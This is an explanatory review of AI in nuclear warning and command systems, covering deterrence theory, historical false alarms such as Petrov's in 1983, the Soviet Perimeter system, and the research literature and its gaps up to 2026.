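# The AI-nuclear dilemma and the gaps in international relations scholarship

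## How nuclear deterrence works and where AI enters it

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each needs ways to detect an attack, decide how to respond and pass orders to its forces. Computers have done part of this work since the 1960s. Artificial intelligence (AI) could now do more of it by combining satellite and radar data, tracking an opponent's missiles and submarines, drafting options for leaders or, in principle, launching weapons. Scholars of strategy and of international relations, the study of how states deal with one another, disagree about whether such uses would make nuclear war more or less likely. They argue largely in terms that strategists developed during the Cold War.

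### Deterrence and stability

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation whose damage would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. The threat is credible only if the victim could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. States protect this ability, called a second-strike capability, by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. A small share of the weapons may be enough. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) cites a Soviet estimate that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an American attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

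Mutual assured destruction exists when each of two rivals has a second-strike capability against the other. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, add that both sides must recognise this, and credit the condition with leading Washington and Moscow to reduce the role of pre-emption in their war plans. The main threat to this condition is counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than on its cities.

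"Strategic stability" is a looser term. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three usages. The narrowest means that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability). A broader one means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest means peaceful and harmonious relations generally. Acton defends a still narrower definition, which counts only incentives that arise from fear that the other side will use nuclear weapons first. Writers on AI mostly use the term in a similarly narrow sense, and ask whether a nuclear state would feel pressure to strike first, even in a crisis.

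In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling explained why fear for its arsenal could push a state to attack. Suppose two states are in a severe crisis, and each could destroy many of the other's weapons by firing first. Neither wants war. But if one state's leaders begin to think the other may be about to strike, striking first starts to look less risky than waiting and losing the weapons they would need to retaliate. The other state's leaders can follow this reasoning too, which gives them their own motive to strike early. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Secure second-strike forces break this cycle because a state that can still retaliate after being attacked does not need to strike first.

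Acton makes two amendments that matter for AI. First, a frightened state is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to try to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a disarming strike, which few states could carry out. Second, the same fear also operates over longer periods. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and dispersed aircraft after two Soviet missile submarines came close to its east coast. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that American officials had examined a plan for a first strike, and this seems to have been part of his reason for sending missiles to Cuba. Such moves can create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind.

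Critics have long objected that political quarrels cause wars, not the properties of missiles. Acton agrees but thinks the objection doesn't refute the idea of stability, which is only that once a quarrel is severe enough to lead to war, nobody should feel pressure to fire out of fear that someone else will. He is more critical of the Cold War models of stability, which included silo hardness and missile accuracy because analysts could quantify them, but left out misperception, bad advice and poor communication.

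### How conflicts escalate

Escalation can be deliberate, as when a state fires one nuclear weapon to frighten its opponent into retreat. It can also be inadvertent, when a state acts deliberately without expecting its opponent to see the act as escalatory. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), imagines a conventional war in which one side lets an AI attack the satellites that guide the other side's conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the other side's nuclear forces, its leaders may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming.

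Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised act. In 1979 and 1980, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, computer tests and worn-out chips produced false warnings of Soviet attack at the North American air defence command. American bomber and missile forces took alert measures in response, but matters went no further. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, though accidents have raised tensions between states many times.

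### From sensor to order

A state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people it uses to detect an attack, make decisions and transmit orders. According to the retired general Shanahan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them.

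States gather intelligence about each other's nuclear forces well before a crisis. AI could sift images and sensor readings to find mobile launchers on land or submarines passing through narrow waters. This helps the state doing the tracking but frightens the rival whose retaliatory force it tracks.

If missiles are launched, infrared satellites and radars detect them, and computers already process most of the data. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who contributed to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), argues that AI could combine these readings with records of past launches and intelligence on the opponent's readiness. He considers the added risk of a false alarm modest compared with the risk in the present semi-automated process. Lin is more worried. In November 1979 a training tape ended up in a live American warning computer,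 and he thinks an AI judging by sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Long and Lin could both be right, since an AI system might make fewer mistakes than the present one and still miss an error that only someone looking beyond the data could catch. Michael Horowitz also points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train a warning system on simulations, because there is no large record of nuclear attacks to learn from.

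An alarm then goes to the national leadership, whose time to decide depends on how the state plans to respond. Under launch on warning, it fires its missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands, which can leave leaders only minutes. Soviet planners chose a slower procedure. In Podvig's reconstruction, the duty officer at the General Staff, the top military headquarters, would set up a conference call that probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command", which enabled the channels for a later launch order but did not launch any missiles. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and even then the leaders could choose not to retaliate. Russian doctrine has mentioned launch on warning since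 2020, although Podvig suspects that the basic procedure remains the same.

AI for decision support enters at this stage, sorting information or proposing options for a human who decides. American presidents already have a paper binder of reference material that officials call the Black Book, and Long asks whether putting the same pages on a tablet would change anything fundamental. Software that recommended one option over the others would be a bigger step because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgment.

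Orders must next reach the crews. AI could route messages around damaged links, but those routes can also carry errors. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic alert order to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig writes that all but one recognised the mistake, and that the remaining centre, at division level, put its unit on alert.

AI can also enter through the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. Russia has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that could in theory lie near an enemy coast for years, while the United States decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber. The last step is the launch itself. Lin writes that in every known arrangement, the leader's order passes down a line of people whose job includes stopping an unauthorised launch. He sees no serious proposal to let a computer decide, and several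 governments have pledged to keep the decision in human hands. Horowitz and colleagues nonetheless think a state might automate launch, or threaten to, hoping to gain leverage over a rival.

### Rules, learning and language models

Much of the automation in nuclear systems today is rule-based. Experts write if-then instructions and the computer follows them, as an airliner's autopilot does. These systems are reliable in predictable settings and poor in novel ones, but an engineer can in principle trace how an input led to an output.

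A machine learning system derives its rules from data instead of following handwritten ones. During training, it adjusts a vast number of internal values, called parameters, until its outputs fit patterns in the data. It can then classify images or signals that no programmer could have described in advance. The drawbacks, as Lin explains, are that people generally cannot read the resulting rules out of the parameters and that the system finds correlations, not causes. Horowitz and colleagues write that an opponent can also attack the system by feeding it deceptive inputs that it will misread with high confidence, or by tampering with its training data.

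Shanahan regards large language models, the machine learning systems that produce text in tools like ChatGPT, as a more immediate nuclear danger than most people assume. An analyst may use one for an assessment that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, that assessment may feed into another, and a leader may eventually read the result without knowing that AI was involved.

These distinctions help explain an apparent contradiction over how far AI has already spread. The experts whom the Federation of American Scientists convened in February 2026 assumed that parts of NC3 already contain AI. Five months earlier, Shanahan had written that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. The experts are right if rule-based programs count as AI. If only machine learning counts, public information is not enough to settle the question because,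 as Lin notes, no one outside government knows how any particular state uses AI for any particular command function. Shanahan's own article quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling the Senate in March 2025 that his command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping authority.

### The false warning of September 1983

The best-known failure of a nuclear warning system occurred in Oko, a network of early-warning satellites that the Soviet Union formally accepted into service in December 1982. The failure involved no machine learning. Computers automatically processed the satellites' data and produced an assessment, and officers at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow, could also view the sensor images.

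On the night of 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge there. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, within minutes, several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) puts the total at five. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the visual picture did not confirm the launches. Petrov told the next headquarters that he judged the alarm false.

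Petrov had several reasons, which Podvig takes from Petrov's own account. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense autumn, a real one would have involved more than a handful of missiles, and the system was new and had a record of false alarms. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that the alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds, which the software should have filtered out. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him over paperwork and moved him to another post.

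Petrov is usually said to have prevented a nuclear war, and Horowitz writes that one could easily have followed if he had trusted the machine. Podvig thinks the danger has been somewhat exaggerated. The alarm had apparently gone up the whole chain automatically, and headquarters were used to false alarms and would probably have recognised this one without Petrov's help. If they had believed it, the most they could have done was take the step of the preliminary command, and they would then have waited for explosions that never came. Podvig's version fits Soviet procedure better, though he concedes that almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist and that most of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews.

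If he is right, the outcome depended less on Petrov's nerve than on the arrangements around him. Petrov could draw on knowledge the algorithm lacked, and the officers above him had procedures that allowed them to wait. They also distrusted their equipment. A more accurate warning system would raise fewer false alarms, but its operators might be slower to doubt the ones that remained.

### Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand"

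Scholars who discuss automated launch also bring up a second Soviet system, Perimeter. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership or cut its links to the forces. Special rockets would fly over the missile fields and transmit the launch order to the silos, bypassing all the commanders in between.

In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) described a test on 13 November 1984. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff activated a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile, which left its silo and flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula.

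Everyone agrees on the rockets, but accounts differ on whether a person or a machine would give the launch order. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and he described it as almost wholly automatic. In a crisis, the General Staff would send it part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If it then detected nuclear explosions nearby and a break in communications with the General Staff, it would form and transmit the launch order, with a small team on hand for some mechanical tasks. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, in an interview carried by KPBS (2009), said instead that once those conditions held, the power to launch would pass to a junior officer in a bunker.

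Podvig departs further from Blair's account, treating Perimeter as one communication system among several. The preliminary command would authorise a reserve command post to issue a launch order, but only after the post had confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. Soviet officials discussed a mode in which the post would fire automatically, with a warning to the adversary that they had switched it on. The idea lacked support among top leaders, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated that way. It is still unknown how much discretion the officers at the post had. Podvig has the stronger case on full automation because he cites Soviet documents from the 1980s, while Blair relied on interviews. Yet the automatic version still appears in a RAND study of inadvertent nuclear war, which includes a false reading by "Dead Hand" among its main scenarios.

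Accounts also differ on how Perimeter affected the risk of war. Thompson believes it made the world safer because leaders who were sure of retaliation did not have to decide within ten minutes whether radar had detected missiles or a flock of geese. Blair stressed that the chance of an accidental launch, though impossible to calculate, must rise in a crisis. Podvig's research weakens Thompson's argument somewhat, because Soviet planners already expected to wait for explosions before firing. But where leaders do feel hurried, there is a trade-off, because a backup that relieves the pressure to act at once can itself fail.

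### The dilemma

States have faced a version of this problem since they first acquired nuclear weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability* describes it as the need to deter major aggression while limiting the risk that a crisis leads to unwanted nuclear use. AI makes both harder. A state that keeps AI out of its nuclear forces while its rivals do not may fear that it will detect an attack too late, or that its hidden launchers will be found, weakening its retaliation. A state that brings AI in takes on new kinds of failure and alarms others, who may suspect it of preparing to find their weapons or to fire faster than they can. Shanahan warns that the mere perception of such a step could be destabilising. Reassuring them is also difficult, because satellites can photograph a missile silo but, as Lin observes, cannot show what a computer program does.

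"AI-nuclear dilemma" describes this bind but is not an established term. Horowitz and colleagues come closest to a theory of it. They expect a state to find automation more attractive the more it doubts that it could retaliate without it. They also think that well-chosen automation could reduce accidents and give leaders more time. The worry is that, on their reasoning, the states with the least secure arsenals have the most reason to accept a system that might fail.

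## What has been written about AI and nuclear weapons, and where it is thin

Until about 2018, few scholars treated AI and nuclear weapons as a subject in its own right. Books, journal articles, government-funded bibliographies and tests of language models have appeared since. Scholars used to complain that the subject was neglected, but a lack of evidence is now the more common complaint.

### From workshops to books, 2017–2023

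In May and June 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held three workshops on how AI might affect nuclear security by 2040. Geist and Lohn (2018) reported the participants' views in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* Sixteen people, many of them RAND staff, attended the first workshop and worked through imagined crises, including one in which Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian army withdraw. The second had 19 participants, of whom seven said they worked on AI, five on national security and three on both. The third had 15, including officials from the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department.

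The participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could badly damage strategic stability, but they disagreed about how. At the second workshop, a group dominated by nuclear specialists concluded that AI would be able to track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on programs that learn to produce realistic fakes, disagreed because the rival could use such fakes to mislead the search. Geist and Lohn named three camps. "Complacents" thought the dangerous tasks were probably too hard for AI. "Alarmists" thought AI could manage some of them and wanted it kept out of nuclear war altogether. "Subversionists" focused on how an adversary might trick the AI, which could help or harm stability.

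The study's most durable point is that a missile-tracking system only has to look capable for a rival to feel threatened. Geist and Lohn suggest that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. The study is slight evidence, since it records the opinions of at most fifty people, years before today's language models. But specialists still argue, as those two groups did, about whether efforts to find missiles will beat efforts to hide them.

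When Horowitz and colleagues called the subject "understudied" in December 2019, they listed three exceptions: the RAND study, a survey of autonomous weapons by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and a report from Technology for Global Security. All three came from research organisations rather than academic journals. Their own paper divided the subject into AI in nuclear command, AI in the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, and AI in conventional forces that might threaten a nuclear arsenal. Later reports have largely kept this division.

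SIPRI then published work by a wider range of authors. In 2019 Vincent Boulanin edited its first volume on AI, strategic stability and nuclear risk, which collected Euro-Atlantic views. Volumes on East Asia and South Asia followed, and in 2020 Boulanin and four colleagues published a synthesis. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) cites Boulanin for one of the more hopeful arguments in this literature, that advanced models could detect threats more reliably and so avoid the failures of older warning systems.

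James Johnson is among the most prolific writers on the subject, and Zatsepina's article alone cites five of his works. In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), he drew on political psychology to argue that deterrence theory, which assumes that human leaders read each other's threats and respond with caution, no longer applies once machines take part. Other scholars dispute this. His 2023 book, *AI and the Bomb*, is now a standard reference for the fear that automated detection and faster decisions will lead to misjudgement. Edward Geist, co-author of the RAND study, published *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* the same year, developing the Subversionists' point that AI can help a state hide and deceive as well as search.

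By then the debate had two recognisable sides. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) places Christopher Chyba, Johnson and Andrew Futter among those who think AI and automation are destabilising, for example because machines could escalate a conflict before humans can step in. It puts a 2021 article by Jessica Cox and Heather Williams and the 2019 paper that Horowitz co-wrote on the other side, on the grounds that better warning could give leaders more time. This division is rough, because the 2019 paper also warned about automation bias and about losing control of uncrewed nuclear vehicles, and could almost as easily go on the first side.

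### The growth of 2025 and 2026

Some newer reports mainly summarize existing work. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Jacob Stokes and three co-authors, brings together scattered research on the United States, China and Russia for non-specialists. In its analysis, the level of risk depends on the role humans keep, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Saltini's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision making systems* goes further towards policy by calling for thresholds on how far states may integrate AI.

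Advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, worried that the popular remedy of promising to keep a human in charge may not be enough if new technology makes the human's information unreliable. NTI (2025) interviewed 32 experts about this concern. The Federation of American Scientists gathered more than 60 people for a roundtable in February 2026. Participants distinguished eight uses of AI in nuclear systems, from weapons research and maintenance to planning and the direction of forces. They thought research might carry less risk, while decision support could carry extreme risk.

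Academic authors raised new questions. Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments on British MPs and the British public to test whether automated launch makes a nuclear threat more believable. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) examined the spread of nuclear weapons rather than existing arsenals, and the contest between hiding a weapons programme and finding one. Zatsepina argued that Russia and the West mean different things by deterrence, and that AI systems built on these different assumptions could make each side more likely to misread the other.

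In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz proposed that the pessimists and the optimists may both be right, at different stages of a technology's life. His article is part of a journal roundtable whose introduction, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also discusses cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and hypersonic missiles. AI is often discussed alongside such technologies. Many scholars treat it as the latest in a series that might upset the nuclear balance, and ask the same questions about it that they asked about the earlier ones.

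The newest work tests language models themselves. Kenneth Payne's 2026 study examined how leading models reason in simulated nuclear crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extended such tests beyond escalation to proliferation, non-proliferation and arms control. Researchers can at least repeat these tests many times, which historians cannot do with real nuclear crises.

### Argument, opinion and experiment

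Nobody appears to have published a systematic or bibliometric review of the literature on AI and nuclear deterrence, so there is no reliable count of how much has been written or how its authors divide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) comes closest. It is based on a systematic search, but of a different literature, which uses nuclear history, such as arms control or the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, to draw lessons for governing AI.

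Without a review of the literature, claims about whether it sees more risks or opportunities are impressions. Fayet (2023), in *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, quotes the researcher Benjamin Hautecouverture as finding more risks than opportunities in the literature. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) describes a similar emphasis on risks. Both are probably right, but neither is based on a count of publications.

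Think tanks have produced much of the writing. Their reports come out quickly, often after a workshop, and tend to end with advice to governments. Journal articles are peer reviewed but not necessarily more empirical. Zatsepina's article is a close reading of Russian doctrine, speeches and secondary works, and she states that she makes no claim about how Russia actually uses AI in nuclear decisions. She adds that much of the discourse "remains conceptual", drawing on Johnson's 2020 article, which called it largely theoretical and speculative. That description still fits, because although researchers have begun to run experiments, they have run them on citizens, legislators and language models, not on officers at work in a nuclear command centre.

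The think-tank and academic literatures also share authors. Geist wrote for RAND and then for a university press, and Horowitz has written or co-written three of the works discussed above. The literature therefore contains fewer independent judgements than the number of titles suggests.

One substitute for data is expert opinion. For *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021), Onderco and Zutt surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers about AI, cyber capabilities and hypersonic weapons. They concluded that such technologies destabilise deterrence by raising nuclear risk, but could also create openings for disarmament. *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), where they presented their results in October 2020, reports that the vast majority of respondents called all three technologies destabilising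 and that respondents ranked hypersonic weapons, not AI, as the most disruptive. Respondents did not expect any of the three to replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Onderco and Zutt concluded that agreements on AI may have to limit what states do with it instead of what they own, because inspectors can count hypersonic missiles but not algorithms. AI, combined with remote sensing, could also help verify treaties.

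The Vienna summary reports that 427 experts were surveyed, while the published article reports 85. The larger figure may be the number of people invited, in which case about one in five replied. A response rate that low could skew the results, because people who already worry about a technology may be more likely to answer questions about it.

Onderco and Zutt's respondents were also mainly Western, as Jaeck observes in a follow-up study. Most of the experts in Jaeck's study thought the debate was centred on the West, but their answers differed little from those in the earlier study. A newer survey of 111 national security experts, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, found urgent concern about AI in nuclear systems and about how unready policy is.

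These surveys fairly record what specialists believe, but agreement among specialists is weak evidence that the belief is true. No respondent has seen machine learning tested in a real nuclear crisis, and many probably formed their views by reading the same reports.

### Beyond American and British authors

In November 2023 the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, published four bibliographies of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing about AI in nuclear decision-making. The US State Department's arms control bureau paid for them. They show that the four countries differ a good deal in how much has been written and by whom.

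*Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) describes a growing Chinese-language literature. One Chinese article it quotes names three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons: analysing intelligence and assisting decisions, improving command and control, and making launchers more autonomous. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) continues the survey, citing writers in the military newspaper *PLA Daily*, weapons journals and international relations journals. Their worries are familiar, including shorter decision times, false data and systems whose choices neither side can predict, and the writers apply them to the United States. A 2025 article by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao examines how American military AI affects stability between China and the United States. Yuan cites it for the fear that AI-assisted surveillance could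 find China's land- and sea-based weapons while AI also strengthened American missile defence.

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, reports that Chinese specialists disagree about how much AI-enabled conventional weapons threaten China's nuclear forces and how well remote sensing works under water. They also debate the weaknesses of using AI to process warning data and draft options for leaders.

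It is harder to tell how independent this literature is. Su and Yuan quote two Chinese military analysts who follow a 2019 article by Johnson. Yuan's own account of Chinese perspectives takes its main risk factors from the CNAS report, and its footnote for the claim that American military AI would undermine crisis stability reads only "Chinese sources here". Readers who cannot check the originals may struggle to tell whether a claim is a Chinese conclusion, a Western argument that Chinese authors have repeated, or Yuan's own summary.

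In Russia, two groups of authors write about the subject and only occasionally overlap. Those in military journals discuss technical matters such as early warning and the command of nuclear forces, while those in international relations journals write about stability and arms control. The Russian bibliography recommends that nuclear states compile a glossary, because the lack of common terms complicates discussion even within one country.

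French writing on the subject is scarce, and Fayet found nothing in French comparable to the books by Johnson and Geist. She attributes this partly to the small number of strategists in France and partly to a belief that AI is still too immature to deserve serious study. Another reason is that most French officials in the field treat the topic as a non-subject that would taint the "purity" of deterrence. Fayet sums up the French view as a belief that AI in nuclear command is either too dangerous to discuss or too unlikely to need discussion. According to the European Leadership Network, the British bibliography could draw on a published defence AI strategy as well as work by independent experts.

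South Asia has received less coverage than the danger there warrants. SIPRI (2026) compares China, India and the United States, and relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports because the three governments have not made their positions clear. It leaves out Pakistan, whose likely behaviour the RAND participants had to imagine in 2017. SIPRI's earlier volume on South Asia remains one of the few sources.

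Work is also appearing from countries without nuclear weapons. *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2026), by a Moroccan researcher, argues that AI changes the conditions under which deterrence is stable without dismantling it, a milder conclusion than Johnson's.

### What the authors themselves find missing

Scholars' complaints about this literature have changed over time. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues thought there was too little research. A year later Johnson found plenty of work on new technology and nuclear weapons, but very little on how established ideas about escalation and deterrence apply to AI. In 2024 Toni Erskine and Steven Miller shifted attention to the decision to go to war. Zatsepina, citing them, calls AI's place in nuclear deterrence a "relatively neglected" part of that discussion.

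Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in 2025 that scholars had argued at length about whether automation stabilises deterrence but had left its use for nuclear coercion, which includes forcing an opponent to change course, "mostly unexplored". They also criticised the available methods, because causes are hard to isolate from case studies and statistical comparisons of past crises, and the participants in many experiments are ordinary citizens, who influence foreign policy only indirectly.

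In 2026 the complaints became more specific. Payne saw a need for data on how AI systems reason in a crisis, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* responded to a shortage of tests of anything other than escalation. Horowitz made the broadest complaint, writing that researchers "lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment" of AI's effect on strategic stability because states have only begun to bring AI into the nuclear domain. He added that pessimistic studies generally make strong negative assumptions about how uncertainty will shape weapons and doctrine.

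Claims of a gap deserve some caution because academics have a professional reason to announce gaps that their own articles fill. Schwartz and Horowitz, for example, described coercion as unexplored before exploring it themselves. Horowitz's 2026 statement deserves more weight because it also limits what he can claim for his own theory.

### Neglect or misdirection

One could object that the subject has had plenty of attention and money, but that both have gone to the wrong questions. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) reviewed the literature and described AI as already "well discussed" in the field of strategic stability. The Carnegie Corporation of New York and the US Air Force's research office helped to pay for the 2019 paper by Horowitz and colleagues. Carnegie later issued a call for ways to reduce the nuclear dangers of new technology, and the Arms Control Association's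 joint project *Firebreaks* is a response to it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supported both the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable and the survey of 111 experts.

On this view, too much effort goes into the idea of a computer that launches missiles, which no government is known to want, and too little into the people who will make the decision and the information they receive. The worry that prompted NTI's interviews was similar. Participants at the February 2026 roundtable complained that public debate sorts people into "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" when the useful question is which applications raise or lower the risk. They also said that policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules, while developers know too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems would behave there. Another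 report by either group alone would do little to fill these gaps in knowledge.

The objection is right that AI and nuclear weapons are no longer understudied, at least in English and Chinese, though the description was fair in 2019. It is less convincing as a reason to stop studying automated launch, because experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz give some reason to think that leaders could gain from threatening it.

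The field has plenty of theoretical claims. Johnson, Geist and Horowitz have each offered an account of how AI changes deterrence, and a reader could draw testable predictions from all three. Whether these accounts need a new theory of deterrence to support them is a separate dispute. But the field lacks a body of results that would lead anyone to abandon one of them.

The widest gap is in evidence. Governments keep the workings of nuclear command secret, and past crises involved older computers. Tests of language models produce a lot of data, but developers soon replace the models tested, and the tests show what a model does rather than what a leader would do after reading its advice. Secrecy may make some of this evidence permanently unavailable. Researchers could still study, without access to classified systems, how trained officers respond to a mistaken machine warning.

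The regional gap makes the shortage of evidence worse. Who does the research may still matter, even though Jaeck found that experts give similar answers wherever they come from. Experts who read each other's work may agree more than their governments do, and theories of deterrence depend on how particular leaders would react to particular threats. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British legislators how they would respond to a Russian threat, and Chinese, Indian or Pakistani officials might well answer differently.

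## The case that AI inside nuclear systems makes war more likely

Pessimists argue that even if people make every launch decision, AI in warning and decision support could change what they believe about an attack and how long they think they have to respond. In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Johnson tentatively concludes that more automation and less human decision-making would, other things being equal, make inadvertent escalation more likely. His later book treats delegation to machines as a matter of degree, according to a review from the Arms Control Association. A state could therefore hand over a good deal of judgement without ever deciding to. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams adds that it is unclear what human control means once events move so fast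 that leaders have to rely on AI-generated assessments.

### Data, opacity and deception

The shortage of real attacks to train on is worst for AI that estimates an opponent's intentions. Horowitz and colleagues point out that there are no data on what reliably precedes a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Experts writing rules for such a system would have to guess at the warning signs, and a machine learning system could at best flag unusual activity. A state preparing to strike first may also look much like one preparing to retaliate because it fears a strike. And no system can detect a decision that the opponent's leaders have not yet made.

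The objection applies less to AI that only detects missiles, because states have launched thousands of rockets in tests and space missions. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes how software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. In 2024 the American company Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. But Agahi distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context that an AI system may lack.

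The opacity of machine learning is a separate problem. The blog post *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that people cannot be certain an opaque system's assessment is correct. Engineers could blame the American false warnings of 1980 on a worn-out chip, but an error in a machine learning system may have no single faulty part to replace.

One reply is that officers already trust instruments they cannot explain, because those instruments have passed tests. But that works only if the tests are realistic, and realistic tests require the missing data. A more practical remedy is to show officers what the sensor measured instead of what the computer concluded. In 1983 Petrov's screen displayed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellites had only registered a flash. Horowitz and colleagues think a display that reported a flash would have been less likely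 to mislead him, though he would have had to interpret it himself.

An opponent might also spoof the system with false inputs or poison its training data. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues reported that developers could make spoofing harder by training on deceptive examples, but knew of no full solution. A nuclear rival is more likely to use spoofing to hide a real attack than to invent one. If it were planning a first strike, it would want its victim's system to miss the missiles, and it would have little reason to fake its own attack on a country that might retaliate. A state that can still retaliate after being hit can survive a missed warning. The attacker would also have to reach secret systems and fool satellites and radars at the same time. A third party would more plausibly try to cause false alarms.

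### How far to believe an alarm

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an alarm should change an officer's mind. Let *p* be the chance of an attack before the alarm and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of readings that set off an alarm when there is no attack. If the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, then:

P(attack | alarm) = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

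Suppose that in quiet times an attack is under way during one reading in a million, and that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm once in 10,000 readings. Over 100 million readings, the system would detect 99 of the 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms. Any one alarm would then have about a 1 per cent chance of being real. The figures are invented, but they show how the result changes with each input.

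| Chance of attack before the alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 91% |

In the second row, a much better sensor makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, but half of all alarms are still false. At 1,000 readings a day, officers would go from a false alarm every ten days to one about every three years, and many would never have handled one before. The improvement reduces the risk of war unless leaders become more than a hundred times as likely to act on each remaining false alarm. That would be a large increase, but not an absurd one, because leaders would hardly ever act on alarms from the original sensor, which are wrong 99 times in 100.

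In the third row the sensor is no better than in the first, but a crisis has made an attack a thousand times more likely, so the same alarm now means a 91 per cent chance of attack. Leaders who reason this way are right if the chance of attack before the alarm really is one in 1,000. If they have convinced themselves of that figure and the true one is still one in a million, they will be 91 per cent sure of an attack when the actual chance is 1 per cent. A better sensor would make this mistake less harmful, but it would not correct their view of the opponent.

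The calculation also supports the optimists. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better. If a second system with the same error rates but entirely separate causes of error reports nothing, the crisis estimate falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. AI that supplied such a check could expose a false alarm within minutes. But the benefit depends on the two systems failing independently, and would shrink if both were trained on the same simulations or if one program merged their data into a single score.

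A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, so designers must also choose which error to risk. Horowitz and colleagues, citing the researcher Lora Saalman, write that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack, while American officials worry more about a false alarm. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) note in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* that in earlier experiments, misses and false alarms had unequal effects on how people used an automated aid.

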